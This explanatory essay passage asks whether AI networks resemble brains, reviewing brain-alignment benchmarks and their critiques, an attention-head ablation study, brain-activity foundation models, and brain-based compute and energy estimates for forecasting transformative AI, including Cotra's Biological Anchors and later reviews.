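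1. Show a monkey a set of images and record how strongly each neuron responds.
2. Run the same images through the network and record the activity of the units in one layer.
3. Using most of the images, find the weighted sum of the units' activity that best matches each neuron.
4. Use those weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the real responses.
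5. Divide this by the noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation that any model could reach, given that a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same input.
6. Repeat for every layer and keep the best score.

Suppose the best formula for one neuron is 4 + 2*a* + 3*b* spikes per second, where *a* and *b* are the activities of two units. For a new image where *a* is 5 and *b* is 2, it predicts 20 spikes per second. If the predictions for many new images correlate at 0.6 with the real responses, and the noise ceiling is 0.8, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Squaring this gives 0.56, so the network accounts for about 56 percent of the variation that any model could explain.

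The other main measure compares tables of dissimilarities. Researchers work out how differently a brain responds to the two stimuli in each pair, do the same for the network, and check whether the pairs that differ most in the brain also differ most in the network. They don't need a formula linking units to neurons, so they can compare systems with any number of parts.

Suppose two places in a brain respond to photographs of a cat, a dog and a car with strengths of (5, 1), (4, 2) and (1, 5). A simple way to measure the dissimilarity between two responses is to add up the differences at each place. For the cat and the dog, this gives 1 + 1 = 2. Suppose three units in a network respond to the same photographs with (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), (0.7, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.4). The dissimilarity between the cat and the dog is then 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. The table also includes a program that detects only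 grass, which appears in the photographs of the cat and the dog but not the car.

| Pair | Brain | Network | Grass detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dog and car | 6 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 8 | 1.6 | 1 |

The brain and the network use different scales, so researchers often compare only the order of the pairs. Here the order is the same, which gives a rank correlation of 1, the highest possible. But three pairs can come in only six orders, so a network with unrelated activity would match perfectly about one time in six. The grass detector has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the brain, although it can't tell a cat from a dog. Using many more photographs would make chance matches rare but would not expose the grass detector if the animals were always on grass.

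### Early results that raised hopes

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that some units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex do. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) write in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. Other researchers then found that more accurate networks were also better at predicting neurons. In one comparison the correlation between accuracy and neural prediction was 0.92, although it was weaker among the best networks. Networks built only to label photographs seemed to be coming to process images as monkeys do.

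Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported something similar for language in 2021, after comparing 43 language models with brain recordings from people who read or heard sentences. The best transformers predicted "nearly 100% of explainable variance" in responses to sentences, according to the abstract (reprinted in MindBlog, 2021). Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better, but performance on other language tasks was not linked to a better match. The researchers concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language.

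Part of this success came from how the researchers divided the data. If they shuffle the sentences before choosing which to hold back for testing, sentences from the same passage end up in both the training and test data. Brain activity drifts slowly, so sentences read one after another produce similar recordings whatever they mean. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that, with this kind of shuffling, a trivial feature that encoded only how close together in time the sentences were read predicted the recordings better than language models did and accounted for most of what the models had explained. Untrained language models had also scored surprisingly well, but in the passages that people read in a scanner, they explained nothing that the length and position of each sentence didn't already explain.

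Still, the match may not be entirely accidental. For example, larger language models were better than smaller ones at predicting the brain activity of people listening to a podcast.

### Can a good match prove a shared method?

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, question the reasoning that often accompanies such results. They set it out roughly as follows:

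1. If a model's activity or behaviour correlates with people's, the model does what people do.
2. This model's activity correlates with people's.
3. So this model does what people do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is hard to believe, because very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Guest and Martin point out that researchers don't treat it as true either. If it were true, a model that failed to do what people do could not correlate with them. But engineers can change a photograph of a panda in ways that people don't notice and make a network label it a gibbon. Researchers who see this usually look for something to fix in the network's design or training. They don't conclude that the network never correlated with people on ordinary photographs.

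It is much more reasonable to believe that if a model works like a brain, it will predict brain data. But a good match then doesn't prove that the model works like a brain, just as opening a lock doesn't prove that someone has a copy of the key, since a lockpick would also open it. In the abstract of a 2021 talk at the University of Basel, Guest identified this mistake as affirming the consequent, or inferring "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q".

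A good match can still be evidence, and Guest and Martin say they do not want scientists to treat every inference as a deduction. The evidence is weaker the more often other kinds of network would match too. Suppose 9 in 10 networks that work like a brain would predict the recordings well. If only 1 in 10 other networks would do so, a good match should move someone from even odds to 9 to 1 in favour of a shared method. If 8 in 10 other networks would, it should move them only to 9 to 8.

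Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that language models fit brain data because they capture a wide variety of facts about language, not because brains and models share the goal of predicting words. For example, people respond differently to rare and common words, and a language model has to represent which words are rare in order to predict text. Word frequency could therefore produce a match between the model and brain activity even if the two used it for different purposes.

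Antonello and Huth also tested the rival explanation, that a shared goal of prediction produces the match. If that were right, the parts of a language model that best predict future words should resemble the brain most, but they were worse models of the brain than other parts of the same network. This is good evidence against the conclusion Schrimpf's group drew, although the brain might still use prediction in ways that these comparisons don't detect.

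A match between a trained network's activity and a brain's also reveals little about how each one learned. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, estimate that children hear at most about ten million tokens a year, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion. At that rate, a child would need 30,000 years to hear as much. Kodner and his co-authors reasonably warn that using language models to understand the human mind is like using aeroplanes to understand how birds fly.

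### Networks that see better and match monkeys worse

Linsley and colleagues found that as vision networks have become more accurate, their alignment with the brain has stopped rising and in some cases is falling. They compared networks on three benchmarks and on their accuracy with ImageNet photographs. If accurate networks had to rediscover the brain's methods, alignment should have kept rising.

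Two of the benchmarks measure how well networks predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, the best predictions improved with accuracy on ImageNet until networks reached about 70 percent, when they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Scores fell among more accurate networks. For the other benchmark, researchers recorded from monkeys as they looked at different points in the same images, and mapped which parts of the images made a neuron respond. Linsley's group tested several hundred networks on these recordings. About 30 percent of the networks recognised objects as accurately as people, and four did better. But one of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

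The third benchmark compares the parts of an image that people and networks use. In an online game, people highlighted the parts they thought would help a virtual student recognise an object, which gave a map of the important areas. A network's map shows how much a small change in each pixel would affect its decision. The best network's maps captured about half of the variation in people's maps. Networks that were more accurate at recognising objects did much worse, and often relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

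Linsley's group partly reversed the decline by penalising networks during training when their maps differed from people's. In the 2023 study, they trained six networks this way, using maps for 200,000 images, and these networks predicted the monkeys' neurons better than any of the 135 ordinary ones. So the decline had more to do with how engineers trained the networks than with a limit on what such networks can do.

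Some of these results come from small datasets. The 2023 study used recordings from two monkeys, each of which saw only 14 images, and the recordings covered only brain areas that researchers had chosen because they respond to faces. But the fall on the public leaderboard was based on other recordings, and the maps came from people, so one odd dataset is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

These results make it hard to judge what a network can do from how closely it resembles a brain. In 2023, two of the networks predicted the neurons equally well, but one had an ImageNet accuracy of 74.3 percent and the other 84.9 percent. A low match also doesn't show that a network can't do a task, since some of the networks with human-level accuracy had falling brain-match scores.

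Differences in method can still suggest where a network might fail. A network that recognises a type of object partly by a watermark may do badly on photographs without one, even if it scored better than people on the original test. Engineers can check this by removing the watermarks. They would learn far more about the network's reliability from that test than from its overall match to a monkey's brain.

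A network can also get a high prediction score even if many of its units behave unlike the recorded neurons. If 10 of a network's 100 units behave like the neurons, researchers can predict the neurons from those 10 and give the other 90 a weight of zero. Sabine Muzellec, Kohitij Kar and other researchers at York University in Canada therefore tested prediction in both directions, from units to neurons and from neurons to units. They used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 drawings and other stylised versions, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*.

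The networks predicted the neurons' activity fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' internal features poorly. This imbalance did not appear when Kar and his colleagues compared the neurons of one brain with those of another, so it wasn't just a result of recording too few neurons. The features that matched the brain also predicted human behaviour better than the others did. According to WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026), the researchers warned that relying on such models could mislead people who study human behaviour.

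A harder test is to use a network to control neurons. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* describes leading models that seemed equally good at predicting brain activity. Differences between the models emerged when researchers used them to design images meant to make monkeys' neurons fire at precise levels.

### Removing the parts that resemble a brain

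Even if some parts of a network resemble a brain, they may not be the parts that solve the problem. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested this in 17 language models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They examined attention heads, the kind of component that Studdiford and Lupyan switched off in Gemma.

The task was to complete a sequence such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B because the first four items repeat. An earlier study had given it to 25 adults, five of whom dropped out before the last session. They saw seven icons and chose the eighth from four options, in up to 400 trials that covered eight patterns. Researchers recorded where the participants looked and measured their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG).

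Pinier's group used the signals from 17 electrodes at the front of the head during the 600 milliseconds after a person's gaze landed on an item. They averaged these signals across participants to get one brain wave for each of the eight patterns, then compared every pair of waves to get a table of 28 dissimilarities. The models received the same kind of puzzle, with words instead of icons, after three solved examples. The researchers made a matching table from the output of each attention head. The head's brain score was the rank correlation between that table and the human one.

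They also gave each head a causal score. They scrambled part of every sequence in the prompt to hide the pattern, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The more this replacement raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's score. Scoring every head this way takes a lot of computing, so they used a quicker estimate for most of the models. In one large model, Llama-3.1-70B, the top 20 heads from the estimate matched 95 percent of those from the full method.

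The brain scores and causal scores were almost unrelated. Across the 17 models, their average correlation was 0.017, and the highest in any model was 0.077. A head whose activity resembled that of a human brain was therefore hardly more likely than any other to help produce the answer.

Pinier and his colleagues then switched off the heads in order, starting with the highest scores, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from switching off the same number of random heads. For instance, if a model scored 60 percent after losing random heads but 17.4 percent after losing those with the highest causal scores, the extra loss would be 42.6 percentage points. The table gives the largest extra loss for each ranking, averaged across the models.

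| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss | Share of heads removed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Highest causal scores | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Best at representing the pattern in different formats | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain scores | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing the brain-aligned heads did more harm than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models, so brain alignment was some help in identifying important heads, but much less than the causal scores were. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest causal scores, out of 5,120, reduced accuracy from 71.5 percent to below the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

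In all 17 models, the attention of some heads was similar to people's gaze. Pinier's group called these novelty heads because they attend mostly to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. But in Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was still 63.5 percent after the researchers removed 800 novelty heads, whereas it typically fell below 50 percent after they removed 800 random ones. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears once is also the answer, so these heads often attended to the right answer but did little to help the model choose it.

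Another group, the repetition heads, attends to symbols that appear more than once. Removing 130 of them lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 5.5 points, yet the researchers could still identify the pattern perfectly from the output of other heads. The model still had the information but was worse at using it.

The difference between 42.6 and 12.8 points overstates the case a little. Pinier's group chose the causal heads for their effect on answers to this type of puzzle, so removing them was likely to hurt performance a lot. Comparing the brain-aligned heads with random ones is a fairer test of whether brain alignment is related to function, and that comparison shows a modest link.

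The study also covers only one task and one way of measuring brain alignment. The 28 dissimilarities come from eight patterns, so they are not independent. Participants with more usable recordings had more influence on the average. The waves may partly reflect how people looked at the icons rather than how they worked out the answer. That, or a lot of noise in the average, could make a real link between brain alignment and reasoning look weaker than it is. Other electrodes, brain scans or puzzles might identify different heads. Removing a head can also fail to show its importance if another head does the same job.

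Even with these limits, the study is a strong reason not to infer that a part of a model helps it reason just because that part's activity resembles a brain's. Researchers can test whether the part helps by switching it off.

### Evidence for a closer link

Two studies that Pinier and colleagues cite found stronger connections between brain alignment and performance. In 2026 Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva trained language models to match brain activity less well, and the models then did worse on other tasks. This suggests that some of what makes a model resemble a brain also helps it do those tasks. But training changes many parts of a model at once. If word frequency helps to predict both brain activity and text, a model that loses information about it will get worse at predicting both, whether or not it processes language as people do.

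In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues studied language models using a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. Neuroscientists usually look for areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. The units that AlKhamissi's group found this way were important to the models' performance and matched brain activity better than random units did.

These results don't contradict the attention-head study. AlKhamissi's group selected units that respond to language and then measured how well they matched the brain, while Pinier's group selected heads by how well they matched the brain on a particular puzzle. Any model that answers questions in words has to process language, so it isn't surprising that damaging its language units harms it. A match at that broad level could exist even if people and models used completely different steps to work out that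 AAABAAA continues with B.

Brain alignment can reflect something useful in a model, but nobody has shown that it identifies a particular method of reasoning. It gives the third claim some support because it shows that training can produce some features that brains also have. But a high alignment score doesn't show which features human-level thinking needs.

### The dispute over models of brain activity

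Some teams now train AI models on brain recordings, hoping that more data will keep improving them, as it did for language models. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that groups are spending tens of millions of dollars on this approach, and that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink released or began building such models in 2026. On 11 November, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how brains work. They also debated whether such an explanation requires modelling the body, which relates to Brunton's earlier work connecting a worm's wiring to a virtual fly.

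Meta's TRIBE v2 shows how good predictions of brain activity have become. According to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*, Meta trained it on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people. Given a video, a sound or a text, it predicts activity at 70,000 points in the brain. In one set of high-quality scans, its predictions correlated twice as strongly with the group's average response as the typical individual's scan did. The predictions can be closer to the average than a real scan is because each scan contains noise from heartbeats, head movements and the scanner, while TRIBE v2 predicts the average directly.

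Such models are likely to be useful to neuroscientists. According to The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, large groups of neurons are active in shared patterns that are similar across individuals and related tasks. A model can therefore learn these patterns by combining recordings from many people, and researchers can use it to look for regularities that would be hard to see in one person's data.

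In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) defends a related approach for language models. She accepts that engineers did not build these models to explain the brain, but she thinks researchers can learn from them by altering them and seeing what changes, much as biologists learn from fruit flies. Her approach includes brain-tuning, which adjusts a language model so that its internal activity becomes more like brain recordings from people. A researcher can remove any part of such a model and repeat the experiment as often as necessary, which is impossible with a person.

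The value of these experiments depends on testing the results in brains. If removing part of a model makes it ignore word order, neuroscientists can look for a brain area with the same role, but they can't assume there is one. Predicting a system's activity also may not explain how it works, as was the case with the computer chip that Jonas and Kording studied.

Better predictions of brain activity would not necessarily bring a machine closer to human abilities. TRIBE v2 can predict how a typical brain will respond to a spoken arithmetic question, but it outputs a map of brain activity, not an answer to the question.

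## Can the brain's size and energy use tell us how much computing AI needs?

People can also compare how much computing brains and machines do. If they knew how much a brain does, they could check how close computers are to matching it, and perhaps predict when AI will match people. This is the usual way to defend the fourth claim, that AI can match people with a stated amount of computing or by a stated date.

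In 1988, Hans Moravec tried to use the brain to estimate how much computing AI would need. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and expected human-level AI in about 2010, around when he thought supercomputers would reach that speed. Supercomputers reached it in the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow.

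### How fast is a brain?

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a much more thorough estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

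His main method counts the spikes that arrive at the brain's synapses and estimates how much computing each one needs. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. A simple model of what one spike does to the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He expects learning to fit within the same range, and other chemical signals to add little, mostly because they are slower or less precise than spikes.

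Another method takes the computing a machine needs for one task and scales it up to the whole brain. In 2020, an efficient vision network needed about 10⁹ FLOP to classify an image. People can recognise about ten images a second, which would take the network 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. The network was worse than people at this task, so Carlsmith multiplied by 100. If the brain uses between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of its capacity on the task, its total capacity is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. He describes his figures for the last two steps as "very made-up". Estimates that scale up from networks imitating the retina went as high as 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

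The third method uses the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so 20 watts is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Ordinary computers erase bits whenever they do arithmetic, so even an ideal one could not exceed about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second on the brain's power. Matching a brain could take more than this, because brains may not compute by erasing bits in this way. The last method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. One estimate gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but Carlsmith had not checked it.

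Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ below 10 percent. He stresses that experts disagree. For instance, the total could reach 10²¹ if each neuron is as hard to imitate as the one Beniaguev and his colleagues copied.

Carlsmith compares his project to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but someone with a better design might need far fewer. Someone with enough bricks also still has to build the bridge. One Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but nobody knows how to make one do all of a person's mental work. Memory is one obstacle. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses needed one byte, storing them all would take the memory of 1,250 H100s.

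### One lifetime of computing

Getting the right software is the harder problem, and AI developers do it by training. Training takes much more computing than running the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of a vision network that took about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image but 10¹⁹ to train.

For a person, the nearest thing to training is growing up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at Carlsmith's central estimate would perform

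10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Training a language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight for each token of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When companies do not publish these numbers, outsiders have to estimate the total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4.

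| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP per second) | One 30-year lifetime (FLOP) | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

On the central estimate, both models had far more computing than a person gets in 30 years, but neither could do everything people can. So if that estimate is right, one lifetime of computing was not enough with the methods their developers used. This does not prove that the models lacked a special ingredient, because a baby's brain starts with a design that evolution shaped, while a network normally starts with random weights.

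Passing 10²⁴ FLOP is also not evidence that a machine equal to people already exists. A company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a network on random letters, and the network would learn nothing useful. But the comparison does weaken the objection that computers are still much too small. That objection was reasonable in 1990, but it now holds only if the brain's speed is near or above the top of Carlsmith's range.

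### From one childhood to all of evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used estimates like these to forecast when someone would be able to afford to train transformative AI. Her draft report is usually called Biological Anchors. She defined transformative AI as AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described this impact as economic growth becoming ten times faster.

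Cotra did not know which biological quantity to compare with training, so she used six and weighted each one. The figures below come from Epoch AI's 2022 guide to her report and assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a brain does by age 32, with an allowance for less efficient design | 10²⁸ | 5% |
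| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
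| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

The "horizon" is how much experience a system must process before its performance shows whether a change made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback immediately, while one that runs a company might not get it for months. Suppose a network uses 10¹⁶ FLOP to process as much information as a person does in one second, and needs 10¹⁴ pieces of feedback. If each piece takes 30 seconds of experience, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁴ × 30 = 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. If each takes about a year, or 3 × 10⁷ seconds, training takes 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

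Her lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the 10²⁴ given by the simple calculation. She set it higher partly because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A much lower figure would also have implied a good chance that transformative AI needed no more computing than AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*.

At the other extreme, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. Shulman and Bostrom's calculation, which used insects and a model of each neuron that takes more computing, gives a total thousands of times higher. Cotra's total of 10⁴¹ may also be too low as an upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that it leaves out the computing needed to simulate the world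 in which the animals evolve.

To get a date, Cotra estimated when a company or government could afford each amount. She assumed that:

- better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years
- the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold
- the largest training budgets would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country.

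Together, these gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median year was 2052.

### The 20-watt objection

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that no calculation of this kind could work. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will match people once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computing just as differently, and that comparing their computing only seems more sensible because people know so little about how brains compute or how the first AGI will.

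He gives the example of speed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain does in a fraction of a second can involve only a short chain of steps, with billions of neurons working in parallel. A chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. Some tasks that need little computing when done as a long chain of steps may need an enormous amount when a brain has to do them in parallel. For those tasks, counting the brain's operations would greatly overstate how much computing a chip needs.

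According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing AGI takes for someone with that knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first on a graph. He also doubts that new ideas only reduce the computing needed for old results. If algorithms improve at the rate Cotra assumed, someone with the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the 2016 program that beat a Go champion, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing. But in 2006, researchers were only just learning to train networks with several layers.

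The 20-watt comparison is a strong objection to the lifetime sum but a weaker one to Carlsmith's estimate. If a computer can simulate whatever in the brain matters to thinking, then a computer fast enough to run that simulation could, with the right program, do what a brain does. No similar argument connects 20 watts to intelligence. Nor does any such argument show that engineers could *find* the program with the amount of computing a brain does in one childhood, or that nematodes did in a billion years.

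Cotra's colleagues replied that they mainly wanted a rough upper limit. They argued that by the time someone can afford to train a brain-sized network, somebody will probably have succeeded that way or found a cheaper way. This use of the anchors is more modest and more defensible, but it still assumes that training a large enough network would work. Yudkowsky suspected that it would not, and that the GPT design of the time would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, but their developers also changed how they train them, so this was not a clean test of his prediction.

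### Which part of the forecast went wrong?

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier, giving it a 35 percent chance by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Scott Alexander reviewed the original forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) and wrote that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible and that most current estimates fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

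Alexander credits Cotra with getting a lot right. AI did improve mainly because companies used more computing, and the improvement was steady enough to measure. She was also fairly close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper.

The largest error was in algorithms. Cotra assumed that they would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's later data put the figure at about 200 percent, a threefold improvement. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network fell 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70 percent a year. She then chose a slower rate, partly because nobody can directly optimise the training of a transformative AI before one exists. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks, where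 there is more left to gain, than on easy ones like matching the 2012 network. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

In total, the forecast had AI's effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) growing 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch's figures imply 10.7-fold. A simple sum shows how much difference this makes. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, or 3 × 10¹¹ times as much. The number of years needed to close that gap at a growth factor *g* is

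years = log(3 × 10¹¹) / log *g*

This gives about 21 years, or 2041, if *g* is 3.6, and 11 years, or 2031, if *g* is 10.7. Cotra's median was later than both because her model included higher anchors and assumed that growth would slow. In a more careful calculation, John Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model and got 2030.

Using the wrong growth rate moved the date in the simple sum by about nine years. If the anchor were wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date would move by only three years at the faster rate, or five at the slower one. So the growth rates, especially the one for algorithms, account for most of the difference between Cotra's date and the earlier dates people now give.

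That doesn't mean the brain comparison was right. Nobody will know how much computing transformative AI needs until someone builds it, and the date of 2030 is another forecast. Alexander says the anchors fit how far AI seems to have left to go, but that is an impression, and he allows that Cotra may just have been lucky. So far, only the lifetime anchor can be even partly checked. At 10.7-fold growth, effective computing reached 10²⁸ in about 2025, but transformative AI did not arrive that year. Cotra had given this anchor a weight of only 5 percent because she thought it was too low.

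A reply to Alexander on LessWrong was much harsher. Its writer accepts that rough guesses can work well when each is nearly right. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7. But averaging does not help if the guesses have no connection to the answer. The writer thought the nematodes should have been a warning, because how much computing worms did has no bearing on how people evolved. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. This shows that the nematodes had little effect on the median, but it gives no independent reason to trust the anchors in the middle.

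The same writer argued that Yudkowsky had been right to expect a change of method, because AI has improved partly by using more computing on each answer rather than on training. Alexander considers this too small a change to count, and another LessWrong user noted that the extra computing soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. Yudkowsky did better than Cotra on timing. He expected AGI earlier, and argued that researchers would look for faster routes instead of waiting until the 2050s for a slow one.

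Alexander also quotes a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Cotra gave a range of values for the computing needed but treated the speed of algorithmic progress as a single known number. Partly as a result, her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

### Does a network learn better than a brain?

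Geoffrey Hinton has also used numbers about the brain to suggest that backpropagation may be a better way of learning than the brain's. In a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he said that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and language models have at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person.

Taken literally, these figures mean that GPT-4 holds more than 10,000 times as much knowledge per connection as the brain, but "knowledge" here covers only facts that someone could write down, and people use most of their brains for other things. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an adult retains about a billion bits of learned information. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that is one bit for every 100,000 synapses. Either brains store information very inefficiently, or most synapses are used for things like seeing,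 moving and keeping the body alive, which Hinton's comparison leaves out.

The comparison also leaves out how much language each learner has taken in. Kodner and his colleagues' upper estimate is that a person hears ten million tokens a year, which would come to 300 million in 30 years. Llama 3.1 trained on about 50,000 times as many. So although the network learns more per connection, it learns less per word than a person does.

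Hinton accepts this and explains it well. A person has about 10¹⁴ synapses and lives for a few billion seconds, so there are tens of thousands of synapses for every second of experience. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 39 tokens of text for every weight. Brains may therefore have evolved to get as much as possible out of little experience, while backpropagation is good at packing a lot of experience into few connections. Which is better depends on the task. A business that needs to learn from a few dozen unusual cases would want a learner like the brain, while someone who wants to search all of medical literature would want one trained by backpropagation.

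People disagree even about whether children or language models receive more data. The AI researcher Yann LeCun counts what children see as well as what they hear. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry around two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, nearly twice as much as the text Llama 3.1 trained on. Much of that is repetitive, since a living-room wall looks the same from one minute to the next. But it may still teach children a lot about the things words refer to, which would help explain why they can learn to talk from so few words.

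Hinton's better argument for digital learning doesn't depend on counting synapses. Thousands of identical copies of a network can each train on different data and then combine their weight changes, so every copy learns from all the data. Developers already train large models in much this way. People can share what they know only by talking, writing or demonstrating, which is far slower. Faster sharing could give machines a large advantage in accumulating knowledge, even if each copy learned less efficiently than a person.

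### Twenty watts and twenty years

Critics of AI often argue that today's networks must be the wrong approach because a brain runs on 20 watts, while AI companies build data centres that use hundreds of megawatts. In 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied to complaints about AI's energy use by pointing out that training a person also takes a lot of energy, including 20 years of food.

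We can check his comparison. A 20-watt brain running for 20 years uses

20 watts × 20 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours

The whole body uses about 100 watts, or 17.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts each, which is up to about 21,600 megawatt-hours before cooling. That is enough energy to run about 6,000 brains, or more than 1,200 whole bodies, for 20 years.

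So training one large model takes far more energy than raising one person. But a trained model can serve millions of users, while each new person has to grow up from the beginning. Altman also mentioned the evolution and discoveries that went into producing each person, but language models benefited from those too, because people wrote the models' training text. If he counts that history as part of training a person, he should also count it as part of training a model.

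Altman suggested it would be fairer to compare the energy that a trained model and a person each use to answer a question. He had said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, about what a brain uses in a minute. If that is accurate, the model uses less energy on anything that would take a person longer than a minute to think through. But OpenAI did not explain how it got this figure, and a model that works for hours on a programming task will use far more.

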